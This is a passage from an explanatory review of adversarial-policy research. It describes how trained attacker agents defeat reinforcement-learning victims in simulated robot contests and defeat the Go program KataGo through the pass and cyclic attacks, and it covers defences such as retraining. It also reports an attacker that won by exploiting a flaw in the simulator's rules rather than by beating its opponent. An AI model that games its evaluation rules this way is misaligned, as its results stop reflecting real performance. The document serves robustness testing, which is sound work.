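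In Kick and Defend, the attacker was always the goalkeeper. A goalkeeper only has to make the kicker fail, whereas an attacking kicker would have to bring down the goalkeeper and still score. Gleave suspected that such an attack exists but would be much harder to train.

### Winning from the ground

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over although nothing had touched it. The attacker won 86% of games, while the normal blocker from the runner's own training won 47%. The attacking goalkeepers also stayed on the ground and did not try to reach the ball. Normally stable kickers failed to kick it, and some fell over. Against most victims in these two contests, the attackers won more often than the best normal opponents did.

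The 86% win rate comes from the best of five training runs. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) repeated the attack in You Shall Not Pass with eight runs, and the attacker's average win rate settled just above 50%, barely more than the normal blocker's 47%. The best result shows that the weakness exists, and an attacker needs only one successful run, but the average is a better guide to how reliably this method finds the weakness.

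In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses at once, so the attackers could not win by lying down. They learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games as it tried to tackle the kneeling attacker. Against the second and third victims, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents. There is therefore little reason to think that the attackers found a special weakness in these two victims, though it is still odd that a player could win 62% of games while kneeling and making no effort to knock its opponent down. In Sumo Ants, the attackers did badly against all four victims.

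### Four tests of the explanation

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the attackers won simply because the victims had never seen an opponent on the ground. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move its joints. Both collapse, and to a human observer the random one looks much like the trained attacker. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests, so unfamiliarity alone did not defeat those victims. The trained attackers must have found particular postures that caused mistakes. The evidence from Kick and Defend is weaker, because the random and motionless goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of games there. Some of the kickers' failures against the trained attacker would probably have happened anyway.

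The attackers might also have won by physically obstructing the victims. To check this, the team made a masked version of each victim, which had the same network but could not see its opponent. It always received a typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. The table shows how often the blocker won in You Shall Not Pass.

| Runner | Normal blocker won | Trained attacker won |
|---|---|---|
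| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker because it could not see what it had to avoid. Against the attacker, the masked runner won 99% of its games, so the attacker had been winning through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Extra information would never make a perfectly rational agent do worse on average, because the agent could ignore whatever was useless. The runner, however, had learned to react to its opponent's body and could not stop when this hurt it. The results also suggest a rock-paper-scissors cycle, although one would expect better players simply to beat worse ones.

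The team's third test examined whether attackers do better when they control more of the victim's input. Image classifiers seem easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions (separate numbers), and the team expected the same for agents. A humanoid's joint positions take up 24 numbers in its opponent's observations, and an ant's take up 15. The attackers' much lower win rate in Sumo Ants fits the hypothesis, but it could also be because ants are harder to topple by any method. They have four legs and a low centre of mass, while a humanoid has to balance constantly. Filan suggested letting an ant attack a humanoid, which would reduce this problem. Gleave liked the idea, but his team had not tried it, partly because they wanted to attack victims that somebody else had trained.

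Finally, the team recorded 128 activations from a victim's network at each step while it played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model of which combinations were common. They then used the model to calculate how likely the victim's activations were against other opponents. The victim's activations were least likely against the attacker, and only slightly more likely against the random opponent. Against other normal opponents, they were almost as likely as in fresh games against the original one, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as against the random opponent.

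This confirms that the attackers put the victims' networks into unusual states, but it does not explain the defeats, because the random opponent caused activations that were nearly as unusual and hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Gleave's guess, he told Filan, was that a kicker might learn to step away from the side the goalkeeper is facing, which is useful against a normal goalkeeper. A goalkeeper with its limbs in an extreme position could then exaggerate this response so much that the kicker loses its balance. Gleave said he didn't think anyone understood the cause well yet.

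Another experiment Gleave described helps explain why self-play had not exposed the weakness. The team further trained the victims' normal opponents against the frozen victims. These opponents already won many games, but they did not improve. The self-play partners had reached a local equilibrium, in which small changes to a policy bring no gain even though a very different policy would. The attackers started from random networks, so they could reach very different policies. Gleave added that two agents that train only with each other may share a blind spot that their training does nothing to correct.

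The usual evaluation would also have missed the problem. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, pointed out that the victims did well on average against both normal and random opponents. A human tester would probably not have found the weakness either, because the attackers do not look like difficult opponents. Gleave recommended that developers of safety-critical agents test those agents by training attackers against them.

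### Stronger attackers

Wu and colleagues thought that PPO was a poor tool for the job because nothing in it directs the attacker towards the victim's mistakes. Their attacker learned two extra networks from the games it played. One predicted what the victim would observe next, and the other predicted how the victim would respond. The team then added a term to the quantity that PPO maximises:

L = |â − a| − |ô − o|

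Here o and a are the victim's actual next observation and action, and ô and â are the predictions for a new move by the attacker. The term is large when the new move would greatly change what the victim does but barely change what it sees. The team set the term's weight at each step according to how much the victim's predicted action depended on the attacker, which they estimated from the network that imitated the victim.

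In You Shall Not Pass, this attacker won about 60% of games on average, compared with about 50% for the original method, and it reached 50% after 11 million steps rather than 20 million. In a simulated game of Pong, it won 100% of games, compared with 90% for the original. The varying weight seems to have been essential, since attackers won about 50% of games with fixed weights and about 40% with random ones. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) used a related method, in which the attacker trains an imitation of the victim during play and receives the victim's predicted next action as an extra observation.

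A different weakness of the original method is that it only tries to raise the attacker's own reward. In a strictly zero-sum game, this automatically lowers the victim's reward. But many games penalise both players for a draw, or give them points along the way for things like gathering resources, and an attacker can collect such points without harming its opponent. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained attackers to maximise the difference

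V_α − V_ν

where V_α is the attacker's expected total reward and V_ν the victim's. Because the victim is frozen, both values depend only on the attacker's policy. If the game is zero-sum, V_ν equals −V_α and the difference is 2V_α, so the new goal is the same as the old one. The team also proved that an idealised form of their training never reduces the difference from one update to the next. In return, the attacker has to know the victim's reward at each step, which goes slightly beyond black-box access.

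The new method improved most on the original in StarCraft II, where its attackers won 98% of games, up from 31%. Guo and colleagues also repeated the masking test and measured how well the victims did against regular opponents. The table combines these results and shows how often the victim won or drew. The "PPO attacker" uses the original method and the "difference attacker" uses the new one.

| Contest | Regular opponent | PPO attacker | Difference attacker | Difference attacker, victim blinded |
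|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 14% | 45% | 14% | 94% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 60% | 48% | 26% | 98% |
| Sumo Humans | 87% | 65% | 53% | 67% |
| Sumo Ants | 55% | 91% | 86% | 87% |
| StarCraft II | 47% | 64% | 2% | 24% |

The difference attacker did better than the PPO attacker in every contest. It was also much more effective than a regular opponent in You Shall Not Pass, Sumo Humans and StarCraft II. In Kick and Defend it only matched a regular opponent, but it did so by entirely different means, since blinding the victim removed nearly all of the attacker's success.

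Blinding helped much less in Sumo Humans, where the victim's share rose only from 53% to 67%. The attackers probably succeeded partly for physical reasons, such as being hard to knock over, so the explanation from You Shall Not Pass does not fully apply.

The StarCraft II result is harder to interpret. The blinded victim still lost 76% of its games to the difference attacker, whereas it won or drew 98% against the PPO attacker. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that their attack was better at exploiting the victim, but a player that fights well would also beat an opponent that cannot see it. Games between the attacker and a weak ordinary opponent would help show which explanation is right.

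In Sumo Ants, the difference attacker exploited a flaw in the rules that Guo and colleagues used, which made a game a draw if a player fell out of the arena before touching its opponent. The attacker learned to jump out on purpose and avoided defeat in about 88% of its games. Blinding the victim made no real difference because the trick does not depend on the victim. Gleave and colleagues had changed this rule in their own experiments so that an untouched player that fell would lose. An attacker trained in a simulator can therefore expose an error in the simulator instead of a weakness in the agent, and a tester has to watch the games to tell which.

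### Attackers that can see inside the victim

In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (September 2022), Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman gave attackers a view of the victim's network while it played. The paper was later revised and retitled *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*. The agents played Google Research Football, each controlling a team of 11. The researchers trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, first against a scripted opponent and then against one another.

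The experiments compared four types of attacker. The first had only black-box access. The second also received the probabilities of the victim's possible actions and the victim's estimate of how well it was doing. The third received the activations from the last layer of the victim's network, and the fourth received all of this information. The last three attackers got their information before choosing each action, so they had some warning of what the victim was about to do.

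All three white-box attackers learned faster than the black-box attacker and ended with better results. The two that saw the victim's activations did best. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 for the second type of attacker and 0.00002 or less for the other two). Wu and colleagues had found almost no benefit from replacing their imitation of the victim with the victim's real network. However, they used the network only to predict and analyse the victim's actions, and their imitation may already have been good enough for that, whereas the two best football attackers received the activations directly.

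An outside attacker would have this kind of access only if the developers had published the network or somebody had stolen it. Developers always have it for their own agents, so the result matters most for testing. The football attackers trained for 50 million steps, as long as their victims had, whereas the attackers of 2019 needed less than 3% of their victims' training, so some of the football attackers' success may have come from ordinary good play.

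### Retraining the victims

Gleave and colleagues tried the obvious defence of training the victim against the attacker that beats it. They did this in two ways with the runner in You Shall Not Pass.

When the runner trained only against the attacker, the attacker's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. The team then trained the runner for a total of 20 million steps, with half of the games against the attacker and half against the normal blocker. The attacker's win rate again fell to around 10%, and the runner kept most of its skill against the normal blocker, which won 57% of games instead of just under half.

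The team then froze each retrained runner and trained a new attacker against it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack because the attacker can respond to the defence. Judged by win rates, the defence failed, since the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner. They also beat the original runner.

But the new attackers won by lying in the runner's path and tripping it, whereas the first attacker had made the runner fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues saw this as progress, because the runner no longer seemed to collapse at the sight of a strange posture. Their view has some merit, since tripping a runner is a reasonable way to block one. But a single round of retraining can't show whether further rounds would have forced the attackers to play even more normally or led them to one strange trick after another.

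Later experiments confirmed that the choice of training games matters a lot. Wu and colleagues retrained their victims only on games against the attacker. The retrained victims then beat the attacker more than 95% of the time, but against a normal opponent they won an average of only 16% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 41% in Pong. Guo and colleagues mixed attacker games with normal ones, and their victims did about as well as before, or better, against normal opponents. The StarCraft II agent improved from 46% to 83%, so it probably had a lot left to learn in general.

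Guo and colleagues also tested whether retraining against one type of attacker protects against the other. StarCraft II agents retrained against the difference attacker won or drew 99% of games against the PPO attacker. Agents retrained against the PPO attacker won or drew 87% of games against that attacker but only 4% against the difference attacker. A developer who tested the second group against only the PPO attacker would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Both attackers had trained against the original victims, so these results don't show how the retrained agents would perform against attackers trained against them.

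Population-based training is a broader defence, in which the victim faces a large and changing pool of opponents throughout training. Gleave and colleagues suggested continually adding new agents to the pool and training each for a long time against a fixed opponent, to give it a chance to leave a local equilibrium. AlphaStar's league used a similar method. Pavel Czempin and Gleave applied this approach to adversarial policies in 2022. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

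Casper and colleagues tried using attackers as training partners to help single robots cope with changes in physics. Simulated two-legged runners and one-legged hoppers learned to move while other agents disturbed their actions. The researchers then removed the disturbances and tested the robots under 64 combinations of altered weight and friction.

| Training | Runner's average reward | Hopper's average reward |
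|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 902 | 673 |
| Black-box attackers | 914 | 645 |
| White-box attackers | 1,019 | 716 |

The robots trained with white-box attackers did best in both cases, but only one of the four comparisons (with the hopper trained against black-box attackers) was statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers also kept only the better half of the 40 robots trained in each condition. The gain is plausible but not well established, and it concerns unfamiliar physics, a different threat from an opponent trained to make the robot fail.

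### How good the victims were

All of these attacks beat agents of limited ability. Bansal and colleagues' robots were state of the art for their contests when Gleave and colleagues attacked them, but the contests were new and few people had worked on them. Some of the kickers failed in 30% to 50% of games against goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all. The kicker that Guo and colleagues attacked won only 12% of its games against a regular goalkeeper, and the StarCraft II agent they attacked won fewer than half against a regular opponent. Adversarial policies may therefore have been a problem of half-trained agents that would disappear as agents improved.

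Gleave raised this doubt himself when he spoke to Filan in 2020. He said his victims were decent kickers but not world-class. He wanted to attack something like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten top human players. He suspected that even a very strong agent would be vulnerable if it relied on a neural network alone. AlphaGo also searches several moves ahead before it plays, so an attacker would have to keep the network fooled even when the search showed the consequences of a bad move. He expected this to be much harder, and nobody yet knew whether anyone could do it.

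## 2020–2023: attackers trained against the Go program KataGo

Two teams later beat Go programs that search ahead. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained two attackers against KataGo. One tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, but stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The other captured huge groups of stones and won most of its games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move.

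### The rules of Go

Go is a game for two players, Black and White, on a grid of 19 × 19 lines. The players take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, called a point, or passing. Stones never move, but players can capture each other's.

Stones of one colour connected along the board's lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while it is still on the board. Players usually leave dead stones alone, since capturing them would waste moves.

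Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple rule set for Go programs. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection in an area that borders only their stones. An empty area that borders both colours counts for neither player. White gets an extra 6.5 points to make up for moving second. Scoring is automatic and removes dead stones only from areas that the surrounding player would keep even if they passed for the rest of the game.

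### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, a program like AlphaZero that took less computing power to train. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Volunteers later contributed computing power to train it further. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked, the strongest with a reliable rating at the time, had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days of training on one Nvidia V100 GPU.

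KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. Researchers often call these the policy network and the value network, although in KataGo they share most of their weights.

Before it moves, KataGo normally runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates the new position, and the result updates the averages for all the positions on the way there. From a position x, the search follows the move to the next position c with the highest value of

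V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined from c onwards, π(c) is the policy's probability for the move, S(x) and S(c) are the numbers of positions examined from x and c onwards, and α is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well so far, and the second is larger for moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has hardly examined. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network but looks for the moves worst for KataGo.

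Suppose α is 1 and S(x) is 101. Move A has an average value of 0.60, a policy probability of 50% and 60 examined positions, so its total is 0.60 + 0.50 × 10/61, or about 0.68. Move B has an average value of 0.55, a policy probability of 10% and 5 examined positions, so its total is 0.55 + 0.10 × 10/6, or about 0.72. The search looks at B next, even though A has the higher average value. A move with a policy probability of only 0.1% would get a bonus of at most 0.01 at this point, so the search could take a long time to examine it.

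When the search ends, KataGo is most likely to play the move it visited most. In training, the policy output learns to match the result of the search and the value output learns to predict who won, so the next search starts from better estimates.

More visits make KataGo much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating on the scale used by a website that ranks professional players, where the best human had 3,845 points.

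| Visits per move | Estimated rating | Comparable human players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | Weak professionals |
| 8 | 3,063 | Top 500 in the world |
| 512 | 4,500 | None |

By this estimate, KataGo is superhuman at about 128 visits or more. The figures come from a chain of results between different programs, so they assume that a program that beats another would also do better against people. That assumption is reasonable for programs that all learned to play well. The lowest figure also has some direct support: on an online Go server, a slightly older version of KataGo without search ranked alongside the top 100 players in Europe.

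### A best response to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues first posted their method in 2020 and published the final version in 2022. Their attacker trained much as AlphaZero had, by combining a network with tree search, but it also had access to its opponent's policy. When the search reached the opponent's turn, the attacker took the move from that policy, so its own network did not have to learn how the opponent would reply.

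If an opponent is too slow to query thousands of times per move, the attacker can query a trained imitation instead. This may weaken the attack, but the result is still a lower bound on how exploitable the opponent is.

The attacker won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and still won 65% when AlphaZero used search with 800 visits. The result did not show whether a superhuman program could lose this way. The victim was a private copy of AlphaZero that had never played a person or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at 800 visits from its results against other programs. A comparison with the old program GnuGo put it in the world's top 300 or so players. Comparisons with a stronger program, Pachi, put it somewhere between the top 100 and just below the best player. A chain of results through AlphaGo suggested that it was slightly stronger than Lee Sedol,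 the champion AlphaGo beat in 2016.

KataGo was a better test case because anyone could run it and check the results. Wang and colleagues had also seen a sign of weakness in it. Michael Dennis, who had worked on the robot attacks, built a position where Black has a simple way to win. Whenever White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them, and once all of them are connected, Black can capture White's largest group. When KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost 40% of games as Black. But the position looks nothing like one from a real game, and an attacker would have to reach its positions through ordinary play.

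### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues built their attacker on KataGo's training code. They trained it by having it play against a frozen KataGo network instead of against itself, a procedure they call victim-play. The attacker learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because also learning from KataGo's moves would have trained it to imitate KataGo.

The team also had to change the tree search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent uses the same one. An attacker that did this against KataGo would be using the wrong network to predict KataGo's moves. The new search, Adversarial MCTS, therefore queried KataGo's network on KataGo's turns, which gray-box access allows. The team tried three versions of this search.

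| Version | How it predicts KataGo's move | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| S (sample) | Draws a move from KataGo's policy output | One query of KataGo's network |
| S++ | Averages the policy over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, as KataGo does by default | Up to 8 times as much |
| R (recursive) | Runs a complete KataGo search | Multiplied by KataGo's visits |

Version S leaves out KataGo's search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo searches. Version R predicts KataGo's moves far better in that case but usually requires too much computation. With 600 visits for the attacker and 4,096 for KataGo, version R would have to examine nearly 2.5 million positions for each of the attacker's moves. The team trained its attackers with version S.

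The attacker's network started with random weights. Gray-box access did not allow the team to copy KataGo's weights, and a copy might have become a slightly better Go player instead of finding a weakness. But a random network loses practically every game against KataGo, so an attacker that learned only from wins would have had almost nothing to learn from. KataGo's training code solves much of this problem because it also trains the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game, and the attacker could learn these from games it lost.

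Training also started against weaker victims. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, called checkpoints, so the team could begin with an early one and switch to a stronger one whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. Against the strongest network, the team could then raise the number of visits step by step. Timbers and colleagues had also increased their victim's search during training, but had not varied the checkpoint.

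A relatively small network was enough for the attacker. It was the same size as KataGo's early networks, and each evaluation took about 1/48 as much computation as one by the final victim's network.

### The pass attack

The first attacker trained only against networks that did not search. It first played against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and worked up to the strongest network, which it beat in 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%). Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

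The attacker claimed one corner of the board and let KataGo have nearly everything else. It also scattered stones across KataGo's area that would have been easy to capture. KataGo passed before securing the area, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. The corner counted for the attacker because it contained no KataGo stones. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the empty points in KataGo's much larger area counted for neither player because the area contained stones of both colours.

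KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and it won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by about 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The attacker's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network could clearly learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo got them wrong because they are very different from those in its self-play games.

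Even a hand-written program that placed random stones around the edge of the board could trigger the fault, winning 45% of its games as White against KataGo playing without search. It almost never won as Black, because most of its wins depended on White's extra 6.5 points. The trained attacker won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

Stronger networks were not always safer from the attacker. As it specialised in beating the strongest network, its win rate against the older checkpoint it had started with fell to about 22%.

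A small amount of search by KataGo stopped the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the attacker won 15% of games with version S of its own search and 88% with version R. At 16 visits, the attacker won only 8% of games even with version R, and from 32 visits the attack no longer worked. The pass attack therefore beat a program of roughly professional strength, but not a superhuman one.

### The dispute over the rules

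The first version of the paper, in November 2022, contained only this attack, and some readers thought it relied on a technicality. At the end of a game between people, the players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. If they disagree, they can play on. Under this procedure, KataGo would have won its games against the pass attacker, since most of the attacker's stones in KataGo's area were effectively dead.

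A commenter on the LessWrong post *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* objected that KataGo is meant to help human players, who would find it annoying if it kept playing after the game was effectively over. The commenter argued that KataGo probably passed early because it was following human rules, and that the attack exploited the differences between human and computer rules. The commenter later added that the situation was "less clearcut" than it had first appeared.

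Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its training used many rule sets, and the network received the current one as input. The rules in these games were at least as common in training as any other set. KataGo's author estimated that they made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rule sets with small differences that should not matter here. KataGo has optional features for playing people, including one that encourages it to pass when a game seems nearly over, but the team had switched them off.

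This answers the claim that the team tested KataGo under the wrong rules, but the objection still limits what the pass attack proves. KataGo correctly predicted that it could capture the stones in its area, but it mistakenly stopped playing before it had done so. The attack gave no evidence that anyone could outplay KataGo in a fight over those stones. Tony Wang wrote at the time that the team was working on attacks with "no weird rule technicalities", and that early results were promising.

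### The patch and its side effect

The team blocked the pass attack with a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory it would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. The pass attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched KataGo, which confirms that early passing had caused its wins. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. Against the unpatched version, it won 45.6% of games without search and 46.1% when each version used 2,048 visits.

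But the patch created a new weakness. Go sometimes produces a standoff called seki, in which neither side can capture the other and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is to pass, but the patch often forced KataGo to play and lose its group. An attacker from a separate training run learned to set up these standoffs repeatedly. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

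### A cyclic game, move by move

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo. Its first opponent was a very early checkpoint, followed by ten more networks ending with the strongest, all playing without search. The team next let the strongest network search, raising its visits from 2 to 131,072 and roughly doubling them at each step. This attacker found the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a large ring-shaped group and then fails to prevent the attacker from capturing it.

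Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, analysed a typical game, which *Adversarial policies in Go* shows in full. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and the attacker played White with 600.

- **Move 9.** The attacker has opened with poor moves, and KataGo already puts its own chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human in KataGo's position would have a large advantage too.
- **Move 20.** The attacker starts to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere, the attacker stays near the edges and lets KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine's team suspects that this makes KataGo more likely to ignore the attacker's later moves there, because its position already seems so strong.
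- **Move 74.** The attacker begins to use its "dead" stones. KataGo's stones form a ring around them, and over more than 100 moves the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
- **Move 189.** The attacker makes the move that seals the trap. Until now, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Someone who had been playing Go for only a few months might have found it.
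- **Move 298.** The game ends more than 100 moves later, and the attacker wins by 83.5 points.

The attacker has to fill the liberties on both sides of the ring to capture it. It usually has time because KataGo rates the group as safe until very late, often until one move before the capture. In another game, KataGo played with 4,096 visits. During a fight around the ring, its estimated chance of winning went from 91% at move 248 to less than 1% at move 250 and over 99% at move 254. The estimate changed direction three more times before the attacker captured the group at move 273.

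The ring seems to be essential to the attack. The attacker also trained on smaller boards, but it built the ring only on boards of at least 12 × 12, and it won only on those boards.

The plan is risky because the attacker gives up most of the board to set the trap. Sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go* include attacker wins by more than 100 points and losses by 155, 231 and 282. Pelrine studied ten of the attacker's losses to KataGo with 1,600 visits and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In six of them, KataGo broke through the encirclement, though often with moves that also made sense for other reasons. In the other four, the attacker could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn but did not. In some cases, its search had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend, so capturing immediately seemed unnecessary.

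This attacker was no better at ordinary Go than a beginner. The novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play against it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

### Win rates and cost

The attacker used 600 visits in all of these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Attacker won |
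|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The attacker trained only against the patched version but did just as well against the original, so the patch did not cause the weakness. KataGo at 4,096 visits is far stronger than any human, so the doubt about the AlphaZero copy does not apply to it.

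The results at the highest visit counts are less precise because each comes from only 50 games. At ten million visits, the attacker won 36. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the type that Wang and colleagues use, gives the range of true win rates p that are compatible with this result. Its lower end is the p for which

P(at least 36 wins in 50 games) = 0.025

and its upper end is the p for which

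P(at most 36 wins in 50 games) = 0.025

where the probability of exactly k wins is C(50, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k games out of 50. Solving the two equations gives a range from about 58% to 84%. An appendix to the paper gives a win rate of 76.7% for the same setting, which also lies within this range. Even the lower end is above half, so the attacker very probably does beat this version of KataGo more often than it loses.

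The same calculation for one million visits gives about 69% to 91%. The two ranges overlap a lot, so these games do not show whether ten million visits helped KataGo more than one million. The drop from 97.3% at 4,096 visits is too large to be chance.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computation KataGo had needed. The attacker played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million, but the later ones took a lot of computation because the victim searched so much. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's computation, the attacker was already winning 65% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 GPU-days it was winning 94%.

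This is still a lot of compute, far more than the pass attack used. After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, the attacker consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games against it at 4,096 visits. A tester of a comparable system with a small compute budget could easily have missed the weakness.

### Why more search helps KataGo only partly

With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly. To test how much a realistic amount of search helps, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each game where it could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it chose a winning move.

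| Visits | Winning move chosen |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More search clearly improved KataGo's judgement in these positions. However, the positions came from an attacker that had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits, and the final attacker set deeper traps. The team compared 25 of the earlier attacker's wins with 25 of the final attacker's wins against KataGo using ten million visits, counting the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average was 6.4 moves for the earlier attacker and 8.4 for the final one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014).

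Each extra move that KataGo looks ahead greatly increases the number of sequences it has to search. If there are five plausible moves at each turn, looking two moves further ahead means searching 25 times as many sequences. The attacker, by contrast, only has to learn to close its traps a little earlier.

The search makes this worse because it relies on the value output to judge the positions it reaches, and that output keeps showing a win until the capture is very close. The search also spends few visits on moves that the policy rates as improbable. If the network misses both the danger and the move that would avert it, much of the extra search goes into continuations that do not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues tested five positions from games that KataGo lost while using one million visits. With a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

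With ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, which is far beyond normal use. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is useful but will not make a program secure by itself, and the evidence supports both conclusions.

Some of the protection that search seems to give KataGo may come from the attacker predicting its moves incorrectly. Version S of the attacker's search predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo's visits increase. The team tested an earlier cyclic attacker with versions S++ and R. The attacker won fewer games with S++ as KataGo searched more, but it won every game in the test with R, which simulated KataGo's search in full. A defender who saw only the S++ results would have overestimated how much search helped.

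### Why more search does not help the attacker

Giving the attacker more visits did not improve its results and may have hurt them. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that its strategy does not depend on looking further ahead. The attacker's wrong predictions of KataGo's moves probably matter too, since a longer search based on them only plans in more detail for moves KataGo would not play.

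Better predictions of KataGo's moves did help the attacker. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with one million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. The team replayed the five positions with version R, varying the number of visits given to the simulated KataGo. The attacker found the right move in two positions with 10 visits, three with 100, four with 10,000, and all five with 100,000.

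An attacker can therefore benefit from simulating a small part of its victim's search. Simulating 100 visits would require the attacker to examine about 60,000 more positions per move, far fewer than the million KataGo examined. The team recommends this partial simulation for future attacks on programs that search heavily. In the cyclic attack, the attacker needed only a rough idea of how KataGo would reply, which a human player might also be able to form.

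## 2023: people copy the attack, and what explains it

In early 2023, Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had analysed the attacker's games, beat KataGo using the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He and other players then beat several more programs the same way, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo. Researchers and players disagreed about what caused it and whether programs with such a weakness were still superhuman.

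### Pelrine's games

The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) compares him to an international master in chess, a very strong player but not one of the best professionals. He studied the attacker's game records beforehand and chose every move himself. Unlike the attacker, he could not query his opponent's network to predict its replies.

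He played most of his games on KGS, an online Go server, against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest program available there at the time. Later he gave it a head start of three, five and nine handicap stones, which go on the board before normal play begins. A professional who received nine would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with those from *Human games*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the non-profit organisation that Gleave runs.

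| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Normal game | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Handicaps of 3, 5 and 9 stones | Won with each handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

With only 15 games, a record of 14 wins is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. Even 68% would be extraordinary for an amateur, since top professionals almost never beat programs of this strength. In the 100,000-visit game, KataGo used a newer network than the one the attacker had trained against. David Wu, KataGo's author, had trained the newer network for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong.

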